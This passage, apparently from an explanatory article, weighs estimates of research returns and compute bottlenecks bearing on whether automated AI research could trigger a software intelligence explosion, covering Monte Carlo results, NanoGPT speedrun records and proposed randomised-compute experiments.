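The figure with the largest weight comes from the falling prices of openly available models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Some of the efficiency it measures may come from extra training compute, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a small model for longer or on the output of a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to a hundred times more training compute.

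Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

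The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published estimates, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different weights would give a different share. The inputs also cover different periods, with the staff figures running mostly from late 2022 and the running-cost figures from April 2024 to November 2025.

The model also leaves out experiments, which matters more. If experiments have two thirds of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, both returns must exceed 3 instead of 1. The efficiency return exceeds 2.52 in only 2.5% of draws, so the 49% would fall below 2.5%. In the other direction, the model never lets AI fully automate research. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain, which may understate its effect.

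### Why the true value could be higher

Some errors also push the estimates down. Most estimates measure only the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so they miss improvements developers make after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better tools around the model. Eth and Davidson report that a single improvement of this kind often helps as much in particular domains as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. They think counting these improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting wholly new capabilities could raise it by up to another factor of two.

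At their upper limits, the two factors would undo the division by three and raise OpenAI's figure from 0.32 to 1.27. But those limits are guesses, and the measured figures for the whole process of building a model fall short of them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year, including gains from training after the main run, which gives a frozen-chip figure of 0.36. The tenfold estimate gives 0.66, so software would have to improve more than tenfold a year for the loop to sustain itself.

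Researcher quality is harder to judge. If the rapid growth of the field lowered the average quality of its researchers, effective research effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimates. If the field attracted better people as it grew, the true r is lower. A future workforce of AI researchers would improve in quality as well as number. Ho and Whitfill point out that the returns to greater intelligence in research might be very high, which would raise r. But if progress is measured by intelligence too, instead of by effective compute, it has probably been much slower, which would lower r.

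Eth and Davidson's other reason is that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If an algorithm lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that size. But this was already happening during the period the record covers. Past software gains both reduced the compute that experiments needed and made new ideas harder to find, and dividing software growth by input growth captures the net effect. Adding the compute savings again would count them twice.

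AI systems doing the research would therefore have to reduce the compute that experiments need faster than people did, perhaps in ways Davidson suggests, such as stopping failing tests early. With γ at two thirds and the language-model estimate of 1.89, each doubling of software would have to add roughly 0.3 of a doubling in what an experiment yields, beyond the historical trend. With the OpenAI estimate of 0.96, it would have to add slightly more than one doubling. The smaller gain seems plausible for a while, but the larger would require a sharp departure from past experience.

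### Tests closer to a real freeze

Contests on fixed hardware remove one source of bias. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR used to test AI agents, entrants race to a set level of performance on a fixed set of chips. Because the scale never changes, no one can win by using a bigger computer, and old ideas don't become more valuable from year to year.

Cunningham and colleagues give a longer record of this kind, in which the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of performance fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They attribute the fall to better algorithms. It is a growth rate of 0.94 a year, close to the rates measured at the frontier, while Gundlach and colleagues' total small-scale gain of about 76-fold over eleven years is a rate of only 0.39. The two aren't strictly comparable, since GPT-2 is much larger than the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and training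 time can fall without a reduction in the number of operations. Even so, the 700-fold fall is some evidence that software can improve quickly towards a fixed target.

We can't infer r from the speedrun. For r to be 1 over those seven years, total research on the problem would have had to grow 700-fold, and nobody has counted it. A contest also fixes the chips for each run but not the chips that entrants use to search for improvements, and many of the winning ideas may come from laboratories that found them with large budgets. A fixed target also rewards tricks that work only for that target. A speedrun would be a much better measure of how quickly ideas run out if organisers recorded all the labour and chip-hours used, including those used on failed attempts.

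Ho and Whitfill propose testing the compute bottleneck directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Random assignment would address the main problem with the historical data, which is that the laboratories with the most chips also had the most staff, and probably the most skilled. They also suggest experiments on how much progress comes from better data and how well an algorithm's gains at small scale carry over to large models.

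The effect would be hard to detect. Suppose one group of teams gets half the compute of another and λ is 0.5. The group with less compute should progress at 79% of the other's pace if γ is two thirds, and at 89% if γ is one third. Research output varies so much between teams that distinguishing these two cases would take many teams or a long trial. Small differences in budget would also be weak evidence about an explosion, in which AI labour might grow a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing anything at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

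Randomised budgets and recorded contests would measure different parts of the condition (1−γ) · r > 1. Varying compute and staff separately over a few months could give γ by showing how much each contributes. It could not show how quickly ideas get harder to find, because a few months of work uses up too few of them. Measuring that takes years of records on one problem, including the inputs used. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies could supply those figures from their existing accounts, without running new experiments.
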